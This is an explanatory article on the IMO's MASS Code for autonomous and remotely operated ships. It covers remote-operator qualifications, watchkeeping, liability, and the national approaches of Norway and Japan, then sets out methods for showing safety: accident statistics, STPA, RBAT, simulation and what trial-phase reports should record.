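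Once qualified, an operator might not have to go back to sea, because Flag States may count remote work as sea service when operators renew their certificates. An operator could therefore keep a certificate for decades while forgetting how a ship feels in bad weather.

Elsewhere, the Code states only that a flag State "may" consider STCW's training and watchkeeping standards for roles in a remote operations centre. This is hard to reconcile with the passage that makes STCW the minimum for every operator. *Maritime Safety at the IMO*, from the Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners, notes the "may" provision as of specific interest.

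A related dispute is over where the officer on watch must be. STCW requires the officer to be on the bridge or in a directly associated place, such as the chartroom. Under the MASS Code, a flag State may treat a remote operations centre as such a place, so an officer 500 kilometres from the ship could legally meet the requirement.

According to IMO's report of the May 2026 session, one delegation objected that there was too little experience with these centres to decide this. It wanted evidence from the trial phase first, and did not want the text to change existing mandatory requirements. The working group kept the provision. The objection has some force, because a voluntary code can't amend a binding treaty, and another country's port inspectors might not accept the interpretation. But without a provision like this, an uncrewed ship could hardly comply with STCW's watchkeeping rules.

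A centre that operates six ships from three flag States needs six certificates, six minimum manning documents, and one plan for dividing watches and other tasks, which all three flag States must approve. Adding a second ship may require the flag State to review the assumptions behind its approval of the first. These checks are useful because flag States that considered each ship separately could approve the same operator six times without noticing that all six ships relied on one person.

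### What seafarers and companies wanted

The German draft lists the Netherlands, Spain, the United Kingdom, the Nautical Institute and international federations of shipmasters and transport workers as co-sponsors. The adopted Code contains much of what the draft proposed, including a master aboard whenever anyone else is, operators qualified to STCW level, and enough rest to avoid fatigue. The adopted manning chapter omits the draft's proposal to address the risk of overburdening operators with too many systems and interfaces, but the approval process requires documents that let the flag State evaluate operators' expected workload.

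At the May session, the Cook Islands delegation was still dissatisfied, saying the draft gave too little consideration to the human element. It asked how IMO would ensure a fair transition to other work for the large number of seafarers affected, particularly those from developing countries. The Code doesn't answer this. IMO had already agreed that labour and social issues for remote operators, who work ashore, were a matter for the International Labour Organization, but that agreement doesn't cover seafarers who lose their jobs.

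IMO also postponed work on the problem of people missing automation failures. Saudi Arabia proposed adding human-automation interaction to the Code, but the committee decided to consider this during the trial phase. The adopted text requires designers to consider users' abilities, tasks and working environment, and contains detailed principles for alerts. But it gives little guidance on keeping someone attentive while a system works correctly for weeks.

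Classification societies mainly wanted clearer rules. IACS's position paper *MASS (Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships)* describes the lack of clear requirements as the main obstacle to autonomous ships. In a 2017 review, IACS found 191 of its own resolutions that required someone to be aboard. Its members earn money from certifying ships, so they benefit from standards to certify against. Still, a requirement that assumes someone can walk to a valve and close it is a real obstacle for an uncrewed ship.

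Some companies now expect people to keep a role in ship operations. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026), a vice president of the classification society ABS, describes a shift from early ideas of fully unmanned ships towards supervised, autonomous and remotely supported operations that still rely on people. One Sea, an industry association, asked IMO for a trial phase with standardised data, a search for barriers to new technology, and strict deadlines.

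None of the seafarers' groups or these industry bodies is proposing cargo ships without human supervision, but they emphasize different concerns. The unions and masters want limits on what one person has to handle, while the companies want clear requirements soon.

### Who is liable when a takeover fails?

The master's responsibility under the Code is operational. As Leite Neves da Luz points out, the Code doesn't determine who has to pay for an accident or who might face prosecution. It requires companies to make software traceable to whoever developed, deployed or operated it, which could help a court but doesn't establish who is to blame.

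Suppose software fails to detect a fishing boat until 40 seconds before a collision, and the remote operator can't take over in time. The fishing crew would probably claim against the shipowner, who is normally liable for the negligence of the ship's crew. But the operator may have done everything possible, the master may have followed the approved staffing plan, and the developer's software may have passed every required test. If the law requires proof of fault, the fishing crew could struggle to show who was at fault.

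At the May session, one State wanted the Code's preamble to emphasise liability, including possible strict liability for ships with higher levels of autonomy. Under strict liability, the owner pays even if nobody can prove fault, which would make the fishing crew's claim much simpler. The owner and the software developer could still argue over who should ultimately bear the cost. The adopted preamble doesn't mention liability. IMO's Legal Committee has its own programme of work on autonomous ships.

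The NUS commentary argues that a spill caused only by software might not count as marine pollution under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), which defines pollution as something that humans introduce into the sea. This argument seems unlikely to persuade many courts, since people would have loaded the oil and sent the ship to sea, and the Code keeps a human master in charge. The commentary also notes that States would still have a duty to prevent pollution from ships.

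Criminal cases could be harder on individuals. The court that convicted the master of the NCL Salten could identify something he should have done differently, because he had kept the key to the alarm. A remote master might be the easiest person to prosecute even when they could not have taken over control of the ship.

Good records would help such a master. The Code requires logs detailed enough to reconstruct remote operations and automated decisions, so investigators could work out how many seconds the operator had. Owners have to keep the logs for at least 30 days. That should be long enough after a collision that everyone notices, but not if someone first reports a near miss two months later.

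### How Norway and Japan have applied national rules

UNCLOS requires every flag State to exercise effective control over its ships and to ensure that each has a qualified master and officers. Under their own rules, Norway and Japan have approved very different arrangements:

| | Norway: Reach Remote 1 | Japan: the four MEGURI 2040 ships |
|---|---|---|
| People aboard | None | Seafarers, always aboard for now |
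| Who navigates | Remote operators, under the first permit to work without a support vessel | Software, with the crew supervising |
| Who checked the ship | The Norwegian Maritime Authority and DNV | The transport ministry and ClassNK |
| Where the Code would put the master | Ashore | Aboard |

Norway first took people off the vessel but kept a person in control, while Japan let software navigate with people still aboard. In both cases, people could still make up for some of the technology's limits.

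The two countries' arrangements differ partly because their ships do. If a 24-metre survey vessel breaks down, another boat can tow it home, and a collision with it would usually do less damage than one with a container ship. So neither arrangement would automatically suit the other country's ships.

### From voluntary to binding rules

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee has not yet decided how the experience-building phase will work. At the May session, which also changed the rules on surveying ships with drones, the working group ran out of time to discuss a framework for the phase. The committee provisionally plans to develop that framework at its next meeting, along with a reporting template and specifications for a database. The invitation to that meeting, IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), gives the dates as 14 to 18 December 2026.

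According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*, work on the mandatory Code is due to begin in 2028, with adoption planned by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. If the committee agrees on a framework this December and drafting begins in early 2028, governments will have about a year of standardised reports to learn from. Few ships will contribute to those reports, because the Code covers few of the vessels now operating.

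Several delegations called the 2032 date unrealistic and suggested 2036. The working group admitted that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as the target for adoption, which it could revisit. More time would help only if ships collected the right information in the meantime. Developing countries may also need the time to train people who can judge these systems, since delegates warned that many lack the technical expertise and institutions to oversee them.

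Leite Neves da Luz argues that the trial phase should test handovers between centres, weak connections, simultaneous alerts from several ships, and attempts to override software under time pressure. Near misses and failed interventions could be more informative than uneventful voyages. If an operator took control with ten seconds to spare, the trip would appear as a success in a report that listed only accidents and completed voyages. To learn from it, IMO would need a reporting template that included how much warning the operator had and how long the takeover took.

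## How can anyone show that an uncrewed ship is as safe as a crewed one?

Before certifying an uncrewed ship, a flag State has to decide whether it offers the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship". IMO uses this test in the MASS Code's preamble, objectives and chapters on approval and risk assessment, but never quantifies it. The applicant and the flag State have to agree on the criteria.

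### Which conventional ship?

Conventional ships include both new container ships with crews of twenty and old coasters with crews of seven. Small cargo ships like the coasters account for far more than their share of deaths. An uncrewed coaster could be safer than the average coaster but more dangerous than a well-run one.

"Expected" is ambiguous too. It could mean the safety that crewed ships achieve in practice, in which case an uncrewed ship gets credit because software doesn't fall asleep on watch. It could also mean the safety that crewed ships would achieve if everyone followed the rules, in which case the uncrewed ship gets no credit for this, because the rules already require the watch officer to stay awake.

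The flag State also has to decide whose safety counts. The Code's chapter on risk assessment lists risks to people aboard, the environment and the ship, but not to people on other vessels, whom other chapters cover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crewed fleet loses ten of its own crew a year and kills two people on other vessels. If an uncrewed fleet killed six people a year on other vessels, total deaths would halve, but deaths on other vessels would triple. Setting separate limits for people aboard and people on other vessels would prevent a ship from passing on the lower total alone.

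Before the Code existed, EMSA was concerned that flag States might interpret the required level of safety differently, so it hired DNV to develop a common method of assessment. The Code still leaves room for different interpretations.

### Three hundred years without an accident

A long record of safe voyages would be the most convincing evidence, but it takes a very long time to build. Suppose accidents happen at random, at an average rate of *λ* per ship-year (one ship operating for one year). The chance of having none in *n* ship-years is e^(−*λn*). Setting that chance to 5 percent gives the 95 percent upper bound on the rate after an accident-free record:

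upper bound = ln 20 ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Ruling out a rate above 1 percent a year therefore takes about 300 accident-free ship-years. Japan's four autonomous ships would need 75 years. A larger fleet would be faster, but rarer accidents need far more experience, and a single accident raises the requirement by more than half:

| Yearly accident rate to rule out | Ship-years needed with no accidents | Ship-years needed with one accident | Time for 100 ships with no accidents |
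|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 47 | 4 months |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 474 | 3 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,740 | 30 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,400 | 300 years |

Even safe ships would often not have an accident-free record. If their true accident rate were 0.5 percent a year, half the 1 percent limit, the chance of 300 ship-years without an accident would be only 22 percent.

The calculation also assumes that the ships stay the same, but owners update their software. If 100 ships received a new version every three months, each version would collect 25 ship-years, enough to rule out only rates above 12 percent. Most earlier experience probably still counts after a small update, but someone has to work out which parts of that experience the update affects. Under the Code, when the software changes, the owner must re-evaluate how the ship will operate. If the description of the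 ship's operations changes as a result, the owner must also repeat the affected part of the risk assessment.

Easy routes cause a similar problem. If the ships spend 2 percent of their time in busy straits, 300 ship-years include only six in straits. Even if no accidents occurred, the accident rate in straits could plausibly be as high as 50 percent per year of sailing there. Crewed ships on the same route, in the same weather, would be a fairer comparison than the world fleet.

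Flag States will therefore have to approve early ships mainly on analysis and tests. A footnote in the Code refers to several risk assessment methods, including System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) and the Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT), which DNV developed for EMSA.

### Finding a dangerous order when nothing has broken

STPA starts with control, treating an accident as the result of an order that someone or something gave wrongly or failed to give. Many older methods instead start with a part that fails, such as a pump, and trace the effects. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) describes STPA's four steps, which can be applied to an uncrewed ship avoiding a fishing boat at night.

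The analysts first define the losses they want to prevent, in this case deaths on the fishing boat. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls the ship. Here, a remote operator supervises the navigation software, which controls the rudder and engine, while radar and cameras send information back to both. Next, they take each order, such as "turn to starboard", and ask how it could be unsafe:

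| Problem with the order to turn | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The software takes the boat's lights for lights on shore |
| Given when it is dangerous | The ship turns across the boat's net |
| Given too late | The software waits for a stronger radar echo |
| Stopped too soon | The ship returns to its route before it has passed the boat |

Finally, they look for possible causes. For example, the radar might filter out the wooden boat's weak echo along with the echoes from waves. The camera might show the boat's bright deck lights, but software trained on pictures in which such lights were usually on a quay might mistake the boat for one. The ship would then hit the boat even though the radar, camera and computer were all working as designed. An analysis limited to broken parts could miss such causes.

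In STPA, the operator is another controller who can give a wrong order or none, so the analysts ask what the operator would see and believe. If the screen wrongly labels the lights "shore", the operator has a reason not to intervene. The designers might therefore make the ship slow down whenever it can't identify a light, instead of assuming the operator will notice the mistake.

STPA can make a ship safer by exposing problems like this, but it doesn't estimate how often they will happen. Two teams analyzing the same ship might also find different problems. A completed analysis therefore can't show by itself that the ship is as safe as a crewed one.

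Analysts have also paid little attention to shore centres. Neurohr and colleagues cite a review in which only the applications of STPA explicitly considered communication between ship and shore. Their proposed database of technical and human hazards at these centres is still a concept, but it is meant to let a centre add another ship without starting its analysis again.

### Counting the layers of protection

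In *The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description*, Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues (2024) also use keywords such as "too late" and "stops too soon" to find dangerous situations, but they then rate the risk of each one. Analysts rate three things instead of estimating how often software will go wrong, because a design mistake can stay hidden until particular circumstances expose it.

**Exposure** is how often the ship meets the conditions in which an accident could happen. If it is near fishing boats for 5 percent of a coastal passage, exposure is "medium", which covers 1 to 10 percent of the time.

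**Severity** is the worst credible result if nothing stops the accident. One death is "severe" and more than one is "catastrophic". In the paper's example, a five-knot speed limit makes deaths unlikely if the ship hits another ship, but several people could still die if it hits a small craft.

**Effectiveness** depends mainly on how many independent measures could prevent the accident:

| Rating | Protection |
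|---|---|
| Low | Little or no ability to recover from faults |
| Moderate | The system can detect and correct some of its own faults |
| Medium | At least one effective independent measure |
| High | At least two |
| Very high | At least three |
| Extremely high | At least four |

Suppose the navigation software fails to avoid the fishing boat. The ship has a separate radar alarm that can stop it automatically, and an operator who watches the cameras and also responds to the alarm. Only one of the automatic stop and the operator's response to the alarm counts as a measure, because both depend on the same radar detection. The operator's camera watch is the second measure, which gives the ship a rating of "high".

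A measure counts only if it works regardless of what caused the problem. Kvinnesland and colleagues warn that small craft may not appear on radar, and without the radar alarm, the rating falls to "medium". If the operator supervises by exception, looking at the ship only when an alert sounds, nobody is watching the cameras either. The ship can then lose that layer of protection too, and the rating falls to "moderate".

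A set of tables combines the three ratings into a risk level. The owner must reduce a high risk whatever the cost, and a medium risk as far as is reasonable. Many risks are rated medium because few independent measures can be added. Analysts should then imagine the same problem on a ship with a normal crew. If the two cases are equivalent, the risk may be acceptable.

This brings the conventional ship back into the assessment, but analysts have to judge how alert an officer to assume. An officer on the bridge might see the fishing boat's lights through the window, or might be asleep. RBAT also rates each situation separately, so it doesn't show whether fewer groundings make up for worse fires.

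Under RBAT, a human operator counts as a measure if the analysts judge that the person would detect the problem, understand it, choose the right response and have time to carry it out. If they are unsure, they should study the task in more detail. The operator ultimately either counts or doesn't, so one who fails once in a hundred attempts adds as much to the basic rating as one who fails once in ten. RBAT sets no maximum failure rate, but the 31 percent estimated for operators with three ferries in the canal experiment should probably disqualify them.

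RBAT doesn't directly assess one operator supervising several ships, so analysts have to repeat the assessment assuming that another ship also needs the operator's attention. If two ships need constant watching as they enter port, a single operator can't count as a safeguard for both. The owner could schedule them to arrive at different times, add another operator, or show that the ships are safe with an operator who responds only to alerts.

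### When the operator and software share a camera

Under the Code, protection should consist mainly of independent layers, and designers have to consider events that could affect several systems at once. A person and a computer that rely on the same camera are not fully independent, even if they interpret its images differently, because salt on the lens can hide a boat from both.

As an invented example, suppose the software misses one boat in 100, and an operator watching the pictures misses one in 20. If their misses are unrelated, both miss one boat in 2,000. Now suppose salt on the lens causes half of the software's misses and always hides the boat from the operator too. The operator still misses one in 20 of the boats in the other half. Both now miss about one boat in 190, more than ten times as many as before.

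The operator is still useful in this example, because the software alone misses one in 100. A person can recognise a boat that the software has mistaken for shore lights, but not one that isn't in the picture. Kvinnesland and colleagues therefore limit the credit for human safeguards to the number of independent ways the person can detect the problem. A second operator watching the same screen wouldn't raise that number.

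A thermal camera that doesn't feed the navigation software could provide an independent safety check, especially if it has its own power supply and link to shore. Two cameras of different makes might not, because fog can blind both. Two satellite receivers from different makers can also fail in the same way if their designers worked to similar requirements. Checking the ship's position against radar avoids this shared weakness.

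A crew member looking out of the window doesn't depend on the camera, the software or the link to shore, although fog limits their view too. An uncrewed ship needs another independent source of information to replace that view.

### Thousands of encounters in a simulator

The Code requires simulation as well as tests of components and complete systems. A simulator can produce dangerous situations that a ship might meet once in ten years, without putting anyone at risk.

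Japan's recent assessment of its navigation planners included 84 basic encounters, 67 of them with two other vessels. If each of the two vessels could approach from 12 directions at five speeds, in four levels of visibility, there would be 14,400 combinations, and 67 would be less than half a percent of them. But many combinations would be easy or nearly identical, so 67 well-chosen encounters could cover a larger share of the difficult cases.

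The Japanese organisers chose the 84 basic encounters to test particular situations, so nobody can turn the results into a failure rate at sea. Even if the encounters had been a random sample of what a ship meets, passing all of them would, by the 3 ÷ *n* rule, leave a failure rate of up to 3.6 percent plausible. The container ship Suzaku made an avoidance manoeuvre about every 22 minutes in its 2022 trial. At that pace, a ship sailing all year would make nearly 24,000. At a 3.6 percent failure rate, about 850 of those would be unacceptable, although few would end in a collision.

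To rule out more than one unacceptable manoeuvre a year, an uncrewed ship would have to complete about 72,000 random encounters without a failure. A simulator that handled one encounter a second could run them all in 20 hours. Experts couldn't watch them all, but software could sort them by passing distance and leave the doubtful ones for people to judge. Testing officers for comparison would be much slower, because they have to steer in real time. At 20 minutes each, even 1,000 encounters would take more than 330 hours.

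The results also depend on how realistic the simulator is. Japan's fast simulator assumed perfect sensor data, so developers need sea trials to find out whether a ship would detect the wooden fishing boat. If radar detects such a boat two miles away in the simulator but only 1.2 miles away in trials, developers can correct the simulator and rerun the encounters.

For sea trials, a flag State can issue a provisional certificate that limits where and how long the ship may operate. The owner must already have tested the individual systems, and the flag State must have accepted any simulation results. Remote operators have to take part in realistic tests, and the ship needs extra protection during those tests. That could mean keeping a crew aboard, which makes the trial safer but leaves the ship untested without a crew.

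Suppose an officer takes over 30 times during such a trial and the ship has no accidents. This shows that the ship was safe with the officer's help. Developers could replay each encounter from the logged data in a simulator, without the takeover. If the software avoids the other ship in 28 replays, the remaining two cases need investigation. The replays are only estimates, because the other ship might have reacted differently.

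### What to record in the trial phase

Shahbakhsh (2026) warns in *IMO's Autonomous Ship Code Experience-Building Phase (EBP)*, an article for Shipping Australia, that evidence drawn mainly from narrow, promotional trials could create false confidence before the Code becomes mandatory. She wants reports to include near misses, failed transfers of control and procedures that didn't work, and to give operators room to explain what happened.

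Her list also includes the time spent in each mode of operation, the type of waters, where the master and operators were, and whether it was clear who had control. These details would make reports from different ships easier to compare. A useful report would contain at least the following:

| Record | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Hours in each mode, by type of water and traffic | How much experience lies behind the other figures |
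| Each intervention, with its reason, the warning given and the time taken | How often software needs help, and whether people can give it in time |
| Near misses, using one definition | Differences in safety before there are enough accidents to compare |
| Each entry into a fallback state, and what happened next | Whether a ship can wait safely |
| Software version and lost connections | Whether earlier experience still applies, and whether failures have a common cause |

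A count of interventions means little without the hours spent in each mode. Ten interventions in 1,000 hours is five times the rate of ten in 5,000 hours. But the ship with the higher rate may have had the better software if it was entering harbours while the other was crossing an ocean. A low count could also mean that the operator wasn't paying attention, so the reports should include near misses in which nobody intervened.

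Near misses can provide evidence much sooner than accidents. Suppose crewed ships on a route have two near misses a year each. Four uncrewed ships that were no safer would be expected to have 16 in two years, with only about a 0.4 percent chance of having six or fewer. Position broadcasts from crewed ships could supply part of the comparison, although they would miss many small boats. Near misses may predict accidents differently for the two kinds of ship, since uncrewed ships might pass closer to other vessels by design.

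IMO's report of its May 2026 session summarises several proposals for the trial phase, including Japan's suggestion to define the phase's purpose, collect feedback in three categories and use a standard form. The purpose matters because testing whether the Code is practical requires different information from testing whether ships are safe. Interviews with owners and flag States might reveal much about whether the Code is practical, but they can't provide an accident rate.

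South Korea proposed three stages, like the trial phase for IMO's convention on ballast water, the water that ships carry for stability. Shahbakhsh expects the work to involve collecting data, analysing them and revising the Code. She adds that autonomous ships raise wider problems than ballast water, because responsibility may be divided between people aboard, people ashore and software. It is also harder for an inspector to test whether an operator will take over in time than to test a sample of treated ballast water.

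The standardised data that One Sea asked for would let IMO combine reports from different ships. One Sea's strict deadlines could conflict with the view of some delegations that the 2030 target should not take precedence over the quality of the rules. Others wanted to avoid making the reporting too burdensome.

If 20 uncrewed ships reported no accidents in 2027, the last full year before drafting of the mandatory Code is due to begin, their record would rule out only accident rates above 15 percent a year. At the near-miss rate in the example above, the same ships would have about 40 near misses to report if they were no safer than crewed ones.
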